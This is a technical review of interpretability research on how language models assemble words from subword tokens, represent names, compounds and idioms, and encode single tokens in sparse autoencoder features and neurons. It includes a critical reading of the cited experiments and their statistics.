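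The last piece is the natural place to look for a representation of the whole word, because the vector at an earlier piece, such as "ort" in "northeastern", cannot reflect the pieces that follow. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) follows this convention for names. It also feeds each sentence to the model twice, so that the vector at a name's second occurrence can reflect the words that follow the name in the sentence.

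### Decoding the word from its last piece

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that have their own token and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer of Llama-2-7B, they compared the vector at the last piece with every token embedding, and counted the word as recovered if the nearest embedding was the original word's. They recovered more than 80% of the words around layer 15, and 93.2% in at least one layer. They also tested typos, which break words into unusual pieces. For these, they recovered the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time at the best layer, and 66% of the words in at least one layer.

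A word such as "unhappiness" has no token of its own, so the table has no entry to compare it with. For these words the group used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a new prompt so that the model decodes it into text. They prompted the model to repeat a word twice, but replaced the word with the vector from its last piece. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the correct word 64% of the time. Three to five layers of processing were usually enough, though some words needed up to 15, and the method failed at every layer for 22.6% of the words.

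Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an inner lexicon, a set of known words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary, and suggest that the 22.6% may be missing from it. The method could also be the cause, since it feeds a middle-layer vector into the model's input, and the model was not trained on such inputs. Another possible explanation is that the last token's vector identifies a word without containing its full spelling. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the small model Phi-2 could reproduce a name exactly from the vector of its last token in 64% of cases without context and in 93% with it. The paper concludes that models do not, in general, store the whole name at its last token.

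In another experiment, which didn't depend on spelling anything out, Kaplan's group made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 real words, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. A classifier that labels a vector by its four nearest neighbors told words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at the last piece in layer 13, but only 61% at the second-to-last piece. If the model were only tracking which pieces often occur together, accuracy should have been nearly as high at the second-to-last piece, so the difference seems to come from completing a word.

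### Token erasure

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the last position of a multi-token word or name simply holds a list of the pieces before it. The paper used linear probes to predict the current token, or one of the three before it, from the vector at a given layer. On 5,063 factual prompts about subjects with names such as "Star Wars", probe accuracy at the last token of a name fell sharply in the early layers, both for the preceding tokens and for the last token itself. Other tokens did not show this drop, but the last pieces of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles did.

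The group calls this token erasure and interprets it as a side effect of replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole. The model can still write out the word, as Kaplan found, if a vector identifies "northeastern" as a unit and the later layers have learned how to spell that unit. This wouldn't require a separate record of "ort" and "he" for a probe to find. The Phi-2 experiment supports this explanation. Exact reproduction never exceeded 19% for random sequences of three tokens, compared with 93% for real three-token names. If the model were simply copying the preceding tokens, it would have done about equally well on both.

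Feucht and colleagues also used erasure to score any sequence of tokens. The score adds up how much the probes' confidence falls between layers 1 and 9 for tokens inside the sequence, and subtracts the falls for tokens outside it. "Cal", "g", "ary" should therefore score well, while "g", "ary" should score lower because confidence about "Cal" also falls at its positions. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the score picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but they covered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8B, which has a vocabulary four times as large, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, and some of the others were longer expressions such as "gold medalists". Although erasure is clear on average, it is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model treats a given word as a unit.

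### Splitting known words on purpose

These experiments locate the combined word without explaining how the model builds it. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied the process with words that have their own token, because the model's treatment of the whole word then provides a reference. They ran each word through Llama-2-7B once as a single token and once as an artificial pair of pieces, and defined

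canonicity = cos(**h**split, **h**whole)

where **h**split is the residual stream vector at the last piece and **h**whole is the vector at the single token. They took both from layer 30 of the model's 32, since the final layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token. A canonicity near 1 means that the pieces ended up almost where the whole word does.

The word "advanced" shows how much depends on the split. After "ad" + "vanced", the model's predictions closely matched those for the whole word, with continuations such as "technology" and "manufact" (the start of "manufacturing"). After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The split that respects English grammar failed, and the one that cuts through the middle of the root worked. Other words follow the same pattern:

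| Word | Better split (canonicity) | Worse split (canonicity) | Top continuations after the worse split |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh + own (0.96) | show + n (0.29) | "ights", "roll" |
| median | med + ian (0.92) | media + n (0.26) | "ation", "in" |
| cried | c + ried (0.92) | cr + ied (0.29) | "ie", "it" |

This is likely because "vanced" is almost certainly the end of "advanced", whereas "d" and "n" can begin many words. "cr" + "ied" fits this explanation less well, and Busigin and Pinter do not test it.

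Canonicity is a geometric measure, so it was also tested against the model's behavior. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. The measure therefore tracks something the model uses, though imperfectly.

### What attention and the MLP contribute

To separate the two kinds of layer, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of splits in which one succeeds and the other fails. In about 6,400 pairs, the two splits share their last piece, as with "po" + "or" (canonicity 0.91 with "poor") and "err" + "or" (0.48 with "error"). The embedding of "or" is identical in both, so the difference can reach that position only through attention. In about 6,250 other pairs, the splits share their first piece, as with "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). Attention can carry forward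 nearly the same information in both, so the difference has to come from what the model does with the second piece.

They then copied one component's output at the second position from the successful run into the failed one. In the example, this means copying the attention output from "po" + "or" into the run on "err" + "or" and checking how close the result comes to "poor". A score of 0% means the copy changed nothing, and 100% means the failed run came as close to "poor" as the successful one.

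When the last piece was the same, copying only the attention output of layer 1 (the model's second layer, since numbering starts at zero) closed 53% of the gap. When the first piece was the same, copying that output closed only 1%, but copying the layer's MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention first brings information about the earlier piece to the last position, and the MLP then combines it with the last piece.

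Two controls make the attention result more convincing. Attention also carries information between ordinary words, so the researchers repeated the copy with sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", which don't need to become one word. The copy closed 6.2% of the gap there, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. They also checked predictions after the attention copy. The failed run's top next token matched that of the successful run's whole word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Copying from an unrelated word raised the match rate only to 3.9%. The successful splits themselves matched in 60.4% of cases.

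Three attention heads account for most of the effect. Their output is only weakly aligned with the embedding of the whole word (average cosine 0.053), so attention seems to supply partial information about the first piece, with the pieces mostly combined later. By layer 2, a single direction in the vector can already separate the splits that will succeed from those that will fail. A randomly chosen success scores higher along this direction than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time, though this compares only the top and bottom fifths and leaves out the harder cases in between.

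An attention head also has to find the right earlier piece. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied this in the first layer of GPT-2 using only the weights. They split each attention score into terms that depend on the two tokens, on their positions, or on both. In one head, the best match for "tarian" in the entire vocabulary is "Liber". In another, the best matches for "Jackson" are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The position terms favor nearby tokens regardless of which tokens they are. A piece therefore attends most to a nearby token that commonly goes with it. Only some heads work this way, and several of the twelve were no better than chance at picking out real pairs.

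### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to combine, but the increase isn't proportional. In Llama-2-7B, the vector at the last position closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Going from two pieces to three adds about three layers, and each further piece adds less than one. The middle pieces pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all the middle positions with those from a failed run, canonicity fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words.

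They found the same division of labor between attention and MLPs in all twelve models they tested, but the number of layers varied a good deal. The table gives the first layer at which 80% of the gap has closed, grouped by how the models represent the position of a token:

| Position method | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, Pythia (three sizes), Llama 2, Gemma 2 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
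| ALiBi | BLOOM | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-Neo, GPT-2 (two sizes), OPT (two sizes) | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Rotary encoding makes the distance between two tokens directly available when a head compares them. With learned absolute positions, a head has to compute the distance from the position vectors added at the input. Busigin and Pinter suspect that this is why the older design needs more layers, but they have not tested it. GPT-J (rotary) needs one layer and GPT-Neo (learned absolute) needs five, even though they share a tokenizer and training text. The two also differ in size, but the larger OPT model is bigger than GPT-J and needs ten. All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier.

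The most extreme way to split a text is into single characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions split this way. They checked whether each question's normal tokens appeared among the five embedding-table entries nearest to the hidden state at any position. At the best layer, Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the tokens, Qwen2.5-7B a little over half, and Llama-3.2-3B between 56% and 71%. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers reduced recovery.

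Yang and colleagues argue that models answer such questions by first rebuilding the words. This explanation looks incomplete, because on the easiest set of questions Qwen lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy after recovering 54% of the tokens, while Llama lost 35.8 points despite recovering 70%. Timing explains part of the difference, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers. The group also removed each word's direction from the vectors in every layer from a chosen one to the last. Accuracy fell most when the removal began early, but an earlier start also affects more layers, so more damage would be expected in any case.

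Larger models also seem to form similar vectors in their middle layers when the same text is split into different tokens. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote computer code in ways that changed its tokens, then compared the vectors for the original and rewritten code in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The two were usually most alike in the middle layers and diverged again at the output.

### Words that have no token of their own

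Canonicity requires a single-token version of the word, so Busigin and Pinter could study only words that the tokenizer normally leaves whole. They point out that this excludes rare words, technical terms and many names, for which combining the pieces probably matters most. It is still unknown whether the same mechanism handles those words.

There are good reasons to expect models to handle artificially split words differently from words that the tokenizer normally splits. In training, the model almost never sees "advance" followed by "d" where the text says "advanced", because the tokenizer would have used the single token. The unusual split is therefore evidence that the "d" belongs to something else, which makes the model's prediction of "draft" reasonable. "Northeastern" arrives as the same four pieces nearly every time, so the model can learn that exact sequence. However, words without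 their own token tend to be rarer, so the model gets less practice with them. An artificially split word also has an existing representation that its pieces can be combined into, and training on the whole token has already taught the later layers how to use it. The model has to build "northeastern" from its pieces, and may not produce a single vector for the word.

The whole-word vector used as the reference can also be faulty. A glitch token's vector is defective, so a split that repaired the word would probably get a low canonicity.

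To enlarge Llama-2-7B's vocabulary, Kaplan and colleagues took the vectors of multi-token words that the model had decoded successfully, converted them into new vocabulary entries, and trained only a small adjustment. On Wikipedia text, the model then predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% before the change and 47.3% when the new entries were averages of the pieces' embeddings. On the added words, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 28.4%. One vector can evidently replace the pieces of these words fairly well, but the experiment left out every word that the model had failed to decode.

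Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, extended this approach to fourteen languages, mainly with the newer model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia, a language of eastern India, as for the same text in English. The group found that the model often builds a word in stages. The tokenizer cuts "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la", and they could decode "Lay" at the second piece in the first layer and the whole name at the last piece in the fifth layer. They infer that the inner lexicon contains complete words and also seems to contain parts that the model assembles into longer units. This fits the relays that Busigin and Pinter found in longer words, although the two studies used different methods and models.

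### Looking words up or composing them

In Kaplan and colleagues' account, attention gathers the pieces of a word, and the MLP layers then retrieve the word from memory. In the experiment with typos, the output of some MLP layer matched the correct word's embedding for 70% of the words, usually a few layers before the full vector at that position did. When they removed the matching outputs from artificially split words such as "eat" + "ing", word recovery dropped from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had little effect.

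The method itself partly causes that drop, because the group removed the outputs that pointed toward the word and then measured whether the vector still pointed toward it. In a second test that avoids this problem, they split the names of countries and asked the model for the capitals. Accuracy was 88% without removal, 74% after removing random MLP outputs, and 41% after removing those that matched the country. The matching outputs therefore contribute to what the model does with the word, even if they are not the whole mechanism.

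Busigin and Pinter reject the retrieval account in favor of gradual composition. They multiplied the output of the layer 1 MLP at the last piece by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, the normal strength, and then declined. They argue that a discrete lookup would have produced a threshold or a step.

A smooth curve doesn't rule out an all-or-nothing lookup, because the experiment scales the MLP's output after any lookup would have happened. Suppose the vector at the last piece is (1, 0), the MLP looks up a stored vector (0, 1) and adds it, and the whole word lies in the direction (1, 1). Multiplying the stored vector by α gives (1, α), whose cosine with (1, 1) is 0.71 at α = 0, 0.95 at α = 0.5, 1 at α = 1 and 0.95 again at α = 2. This curve rises and falls smoothly, as in the experiment, even though the lookup was all-or-nothing. A better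 test would change the MLP's input gradually, for instance by blending the attention outputs for "po" and "err", and check whether the MLP's output jumps from one word to the other.

The two accounts also differ less than they seem to. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning the model may combine several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. Some kind of storage is also hard to avoid. As Feucht and colleagues point out, nobody could work out the meaning of "patrolling" from the tokens "pat" and "rolling", so the model must have learned it for that combination.

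### Names of people

Names are an example of why such storage is difficult to find. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how a model with 2.8 billion parameters identifies an athlete's sport from a two-token name. They reduced the process to five MLP layers that receive the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. These layers identified the sport with 86% accuracy.

The model needs a non-linear step that responds to the combination of the two parts, because adding them is not enough. Suppose a "basketball" neuron adds one score for the first name to another for the surname, and activates when the total passes a threshold. If it activates on both "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan", the four scores add up to more than twice the threshold. "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" use the same four scores, so at least one of them must activate the neuron too.

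Experiments contradicted the simplest explanation, which is that a set of neurons each detect certain full names and output everything the model knows about those people. Cutting the connections between the five layers hurt performance, so later layers use the output of earlier ones. In tests of nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's importance for one fact also had little correlation with its importance for the others.

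A second hypothesis was that the first layers scramble each name into a code unlike any other name's, which later layers then look up. A pure version of this also failed, because information about the sport emerged fairly gradually across the layers, and the early layers responded more strongly to known names than to made-up combinations. The team thinks a partial version may be true but says it is extremely hard to falsify. At least for names, it is probably a mistake to look for one neuron or one layer that stores the facts about a person.

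### Compound words

A phrase such as "social security" is made of two complete words but has a meaning that neither word has alone. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) took 21 such compounds and searched the Pythia models for neurons that respond to a compound but not to either of its words in other contexts. They found many that made this distinction almost perfectly.

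On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model activated on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Of its 20 strongest activations across 10 billion tokens, 16 came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a label based on those activations would have been very misleading.

Several of these neurons together can still identify a phrase. For "social security", the group added up the activations of three neurons in one layer. Each neuron also responds to other phrases, some more strongly, but the three have few of those phrases in common. If each neuron's activation is about 1 for "social security" and an unrelated phrase typically activates only one of them, the sum is near 3 for "social security" and near 1 for most other phrases. In the experiment, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from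 all other combinations in the sample.

This is superposition in unusually favorable conditions, because only one two-token phrase can end at any given position. A model can therefore pack very many phrases into few neurons with little interference. Gurnee and colleagues also found large input weights combined with strongly negative biases in the early layers, as their idealized model of phrase detection predicts. Their evidence is mainly about when the neurons activate, and they did not remove the three neurons to see whether the model still treats "social security" as a unit.

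### Idioms

Idioms are harder still, because the literal reading often remains possible. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 245 idioms that people had rated as having a plausible literal meaning. The researchers put each idiom into an unfinished sentence, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". They then added up the probabilities of 20 next words that fit the figurative reading ("old", "sick") and, separately, of 20 that fit the literal one ("angry", "mad").

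In Llama-3.2-1B, the figurative reading of an idiom depends on the first few layers. When the group replaced the layer 1 attention output at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences, the figurative total fell by 0.30 and the literal total rose by 0.16. The same change had much less effect on plain paraphrases such as "He would die because he was so". Copying the early MLP outputs and those of 20 selected attention heads from the idiom into "kick the container" raised the figurative total by 0.17 on average and lowered the literal total by 0.29. The effects varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58, so copying must have had little effect, or even the opposite effect, for some idioms.

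The literal reading of the idiom also persists. Patching at different positions suggests that the figurative reading passes mainly through the word after the idiom, "because", while the literal reading passes more directly from the idiom to the end of the sentence. Feucht and colleagues gave "break a leg" as an example of a phrase a model might store as a unit, but they measured erasure only for names and words. If the literal sense of "kick the bucket" is still available at the output, the model has probably not fused the phrase as completely as it fuses the pieces of a word.

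Oh and colleagues also put a sentence before the idiom, such as one about a vending machine that ate the man's coins. Even when the context favored the literal meaning, removing the layer 1 MLP output lowered the figurative total by as much as 0.33, so the early layers had still retrieved the figurative meaning to some extent. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then shifted the balance toward the literal meaning. An idiom's words therefore seem to be enough to bring up its figurative meaning, but not to determine which meaning the model uses. They kept only cases where the context had pushed the model in the right direction, so the experiment doesn't measure how often context fails to override the idiom.

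## Features and neurons that respond to one token or a short phrase

The experiments on split words, names and idioms started with chosen words and examined how the model represents them. Researchers can also start with a whole dictionary of SAE features, or all the neurons in a model, and count how many respond to one particular token. If every word had its own feature or neuron, the claim that a word activates a feature would be almost trivially true. For GPT-2 small, published counts range from about one in 800 features to more than a third, mostly because the studies counted different things.

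### Features for common tokens and pairs

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. They estimate that 35% to 45% of its features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some features must do both.

To find single-token features, the researchers gave the model each token in its vocabulary, preceded only by the start-of-text marker, and recorded which features activated. In layer 8 of 12, 76% of features responded to at least one lone token. For 39% of those features, the test predicted the token that activated the feature most strongly, and for 66% it predicted at least one of the top tokens. A minority of the layer's features did not activate even on the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these had more interesting meanings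 when inspected.

Dooms and Wilhelm trace the pattern to how SAEs are trained. Training minimizes an SAE's average error over many activation vectors, and some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens and a feature for it lowers the squared error by 1 each time, that feature lowers the average error by 0.05. A feature for unreliable narrators that is relevant once in 100,000 tokens and lowers the error by 10 each time would lower the average by only 0.0001, so training strongly favors the feature for "the". Consistent with this explanation, the error in layers 5, 8 and 11 was lower for common tokens than for rare ones, though the trend was weaker for token pairs.

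The account also requires that the last few tokens determine most of the vector, because otherwise a feature for a short sequence wouldn't reconstruct much. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the last three tokens generally gave a good approximation in every layer of GPT-2 small. They also compared the final vectors of 38,000 prompts with the vectors of lone tokens, and the prompt's last token often ranked near the top for similarity. This ranking is better evidence than the high cosine similarities they report, since Ethayarajh found that even unrelated words have similar vectors in GPT-2.

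Dictionary size also affects the count. Small SAEs have no room for features devoted to one token or a small set of tokens. Medium-sized SAEs have features for groups of tokens, and the largest have features for specific tokens. Whether "harbor" has its own feature can therefore depend on how many features the researcher chose to train.

### A lookup table for tokens

If token identity takes up so much of the dictionary, one remedy is to store it elsewhere. Dooms and Wilhelm add a table with one vector per vocabulary entry, so that the reconstruction becomes

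**x̂** = **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + **T**(t)

where **T**(t) is the table's vector for the current token. The encoder doesn't change. At the start of training, they fill the table with the vectors that the model computes for each token without context.

The two toy vectors for "bank" from the first section, (1, 1, 0) after "rowed" and (0.5, 0, 1) after "wrote", show the effect. If the table's entry for "bank" is (0.75, 0.5, 0.5), the features have to supply only the part that depends on context, which is (0.25, 0.5, −0.5) in the first sentence and (−0.25, −0.5, 0.5) in the second.

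In the tokenized SAEs, fewer than 5% of the features activated on any lone token. These SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features and trained six to ten times faster. In one of them, the table mistakenly stayed at its starting values throughout training, which suggests that the lone-token vectors account for much of the benefit. The table also helped in three layers of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, though Dooms and Wilhelm could do only a short training run there.

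It is less certain whether the freed features are more meaningful. In a blind comparison, the two researchers rated features from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning). The average rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for one type of SAE and from 1.7 to 3.0 for another. RES-JB, which has no table, scored 2.5, so the size of the improvement depends on the baseline SAE. The researchers scored only 20 features by hand and call the result preliminary.

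### Counting features for whole words

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, set a much stricter standard. They searched 3.9 million features from six models for single-token features, meaning features whose activity one word and its variants dominate. For each feature, they took the 20 strongest entries on its list of activating tokens and applied three criteria:

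- The gap, (v₁ − v₂)/v₁, must be at least 0.3, where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activation values.
- The purity, which is the share of the 20 places taken by one word and its variants, must be at least 0.6.
- The top token must begin with a space or its equivalent, which excludes word fragments.

For example, a hypothetical feature might have its highest value, 10, on " harbor" and its second highest, 6.5, on " Harbor". Its gap is (10 − 6.5)/10 = 0.35. If forms of "harbor" fill 13 of the 20 places, its purity is 0.65, and it passes all three tests even if "dock" and "pier" fill the other seven. If the value for " Harbor" rises to 8, the gap drops to 0.2 and the feature fails. It would fail even if forms of "harbor" filled all 20 places, because the gap compares the two highest values without grouping variants of the same word.

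The grouping of variants follows spelling more than meaning. In one example from GPT-2 small, a feature for "Parks" also activates on "parking". The paper lists purity values such as 0.81 and 0.64, which don't quite match the formula, because purity over 20 places can only be a multiple of 0.05.

Cho and colleagues call their thresholds conservative because, in a random baseline, the 99th percentile of the gap is 0.77. But a cutoff of 0.3 is far below that, so random values could easily pass it. The filtering has to come mainly from the other two criteria, as the counts for GPT-2 small confirm:

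| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Whole words only | Features found in 12 layers | Share of one layer's width | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

The fifth column gives the paper's reported percentages, which divide a count from all 12 layers by the 24,576 features in one layer. The last column divides the same count by all 294,912 features. The main result, 364 features, is therefore 1.48% by the paper's measure but 0.12% of the features examined. The 29.2% in the first row is close to the figure from Dooms and Wilhelm only by coincidence, because it uses the one-layer denominator.

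The whole-word rule removes 91% of the features that pass the other two tests at the main thresholds, so most features this selective respond to word fragments.

### Why the two counts differ

Both studies used RES-JB, so their results can be compared within a single layer. In layer 8, three-quarters of the 24,576 features respond to at least one token presented on its own, but only one feature meets the criteria of Cho and colleagues.

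The lone-token test checks whether a token can activate the feature without any other text. Cho's criteria test whether the feature responds to little besides that token. A feature for waterfronts that activates about equally on "harbor", "dock" and "pier" passes the lone-token test for each word but fails Cho's criteria. Neither method establishes lexical sufficiency, because a feature that activates on "bank" alone may not activate when "bank" follows "She wrote to the".

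Of the 364 single-token features in GPT-2 small, 331 are in the first layer, where the vectors still contain little besides the current token. Even if all 364 represent different tokens, they cover less than 1% of the vocabulary. By this standard, most words have no feature of their own, and the model has to represent them with combinations of features.

Cho and colleagues describe the words that do have a single-token feature as a "Goldilocks zone" of medium frequency, but the clear shortfall is among rarer tokens. The first layer has about one such feature for every 40 tokens between the 1,000th and 10,000th most common, one for every 50 of the top 1,000, and one for every 440 rarer tokens. The medium-frequency group accounts for two-thirds of these features and the top 1,000 for only 5.7%, largely because the medium-frequency group has nine times as many tokens. The shortfall among rarer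 tokens fits Dooms and Wilhelm's account, in which less common tokens have to share features.

The reported decline with model size is harder to accept. Prevalence falls from 1.48% in GPT-2 small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. But the paper also reports 0.50% for Gemma-2-2B's first layer alone. A count over all layers can't be smaller than the count for one of them, so the figures for different models don't all follow the stated definition. GPT-2 and Gemma also differ in vocabulary and training text.

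A feature's description does not always show whether the feature responds to a single token. The features come from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features with automatically written descriptions. The description contained the token that activates the feature most for 64% of the single-token features, compared with 8% of the others.

### Deleting a single-token feature

A feature that responds to a word may have no effect on the model's output, so Cho and colleagues deleted single-token features one at a time. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its activation times its decoder direction from the residual stream, let the rest of the model run, and recorded the change in the output score of the feature's token. They averaged the change over 4,096 passages of ordinary text and compared it with the effect of deleting other features of similar strength.

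These experiments used a second method to identify the features, because the first had found almost none in the LlamaScope SAEs. The second method compared each decoder direction with every token embedding and kept the features that matched one token much better than any other. The cutoff was the 99th percentile in each layer, so this method can select at most about 1% of the features in any layer. The paper finds rates between 0.92% and 0.99% in six types of SAE on the same layer and treats this as a sign that the type of SAE hardly matters, but the cutoff would produce similar rates in any case.

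The drop was significantly larger than for the comparison features in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer and SAE tested. The drops are often tiny. For the GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the median change in the score was −0.0024, which lowers the odds of the token by about a quarter of one percent if the other scores stay the same. A statistically significant drop is consistent, but it can still have little effect on the output.

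The drops are small partly because of what the experiment measured. At the position of "bank", the output score for "bank" reflects how likely the model is to produce "bank" again as the next word, and "bank" rarely follows itself. A feature could contribute heavily to the model's representation of "bank" and barely affect that score. Its effect would appear in the predictions for words such as "account" or "erosion", which the experiment did not measure.

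The second method also risks being circular, because it picks features that point toward a token's embedding, and removing any such feature may lower that token's score simply because of its direction. To check this, Cho and colleagues compared the single-token features with other features that pointed as closely as possible toward the same embedding. The single-token features still had significantly larger effects in eight of nine layers, though the comparison features were often poorly matched. In one Llama layer, the comparison features lowered the score by 1.3 on average and the single-token features by 1.9, so direction alone could account for much of the effect there.

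Deletions in late layers changed the output score most. On Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the score dropped by an average of 0.02 for deletions in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 for those in the last quarter. A late feature that points toward "bank" may well help the model produce "bank" next, and if so, the score is a fair test of its role. An early feature is more likely to indicate that "bank" has just appeared.

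Early deletions did more total damage to later layers than late deletions did. Cho and colleagues read each later layer's vector as if it were the model's final one, a method called the logit lens, and added up the disturbance across layers. The total was 4 to 16 times as large for early deletions, partly because more layers follow them. In a model with 26 layers, an early layer has about 22 layers after it and a late one has about three, so equal damage to every later layer would give a ratio of about seven. Only one of the four comparisons had a ratio clearly above seven.

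### The same word in different dictionaries

The SAEs in the study belong to families, each with its own training recipe, that differ in, among other things, the rule that determines which features are active. GemmaScope uses JumpReLU, which sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each vector. BatchTopK applies a similar limit to a whole batch of vectors, so some vectors can have more active features than others. The LlamaScope SAEs were TopK models that their developers converted to JumpReLU after training.

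Besides the output score, Cho and colleagues measured "recovery". They used the logit lens again to read the token's rank at the layer of the deletion, and counted the feature as redundant if the rank after deletion was at most twice the rank before. For example, a token that started in 10th place would count as recovered if it fell no further than 20th.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Features whose token recovers its rank | Median change in output score |
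|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% | −0.0024 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% | −0.0050 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% | −0.0055 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% | −0.0030 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% | −0.0270 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% | −0.3744 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% | −0.0031 |

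The paper emphasizes that 96% to 98% of LlamaScope features are redundant by this measure, compared with 62% to 71% of GemmaScope features on the two Gemma 2 models. This difference could come from the models, because the paper tested LlamaScope only on Llama-type models and GemmaScope only on Gemma models, although the abstract describes it as a difference on the same base model. The third GemmaScope test, on Gemma-3-1B, gave 91%, close to the LlamaScope range.

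"Redundant" may also be the wrong word for the Llama features. Recovery is measured at the layer where the feature is deleted, before later layers could compensate, so a high figure means only that the rest of the vector still points toward the token. Deleting one of these features lowers the token's score at the model's output far more than in any other row. Scores in different models may not be on the same scale, but the two measures clearly differ on which features matter.

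Comparisons within one model provide better evidence that the choice of SAE matters. On Gemma-3-1B, recovery was 91% with GemmaScope and 68% with BatchTopK. Across 627 matched pairs of features for the same token in the same layer of a Gemma model, recovery was nearly the same for the two SAE families, but deleting the BatchTopK feature disturbed the later layers almost twice as much. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, deleting the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's score by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

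For 93% of the pairs from code and mathematics, such as "createElement", the two families agreed closely on how many later layers a deletion disturbed, compared with only 29% of the pairs from function words. The 183 pairs from code and mathematics involve just 44 different tokens, which recur from layer to layer, so they are not 183 independent observations.

The rule for choosing active features doesn't explain the difference on its own. With dictionaries of equal size in layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, deleting a JumpReLU feature lowered the token's rank more than deleting a TopK feature did, whereas in the matched pairs the JumpReLU family had the smaller effect. Another experiment in that layer is easier to interpret. It used the same language model and vectors throughout and varied how many features TopK could use per vector. Deleting a single-token feature lowered the score by an average of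 0.152 with 25 features per vector, 0.094 with 50, 0.060 with 75, and 0.036 with 100.

This pattern makes sense if the SAE divides a fixed amount of information among the features it may use. Suppose the vector at "bank" extends 4 units in a direction that identifies the word. One SAE might assign all 4 units to a single feature, while another assigns 2 to each of two features. Deleting one feature removes 4 units in the first case and 2 in the second. The model's information about "bank" is the same in both cases, but the ablation result also depends on the SAE, so a feature that is necessary in one SAE may not have a necessary counterpart in another. Cho and colleagues recommend repeating such tests when switching to another family of SAEs.

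### The case for neurons

Neurons avoid this problem because a model has only one set of them, and no second network determines the boundaries between them. Researchers have objected to using neurons because they mix unrelated concepts. Bricken's group at Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still starts from the premise that neurons mix features.

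Cammarata, who helped discover the classic examples in Inception v1, now thinks they were misread. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, the essay argues that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. In the original network's last layer, a person could interpret almost none of the neurons. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, with architectural improvements that later became standard, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

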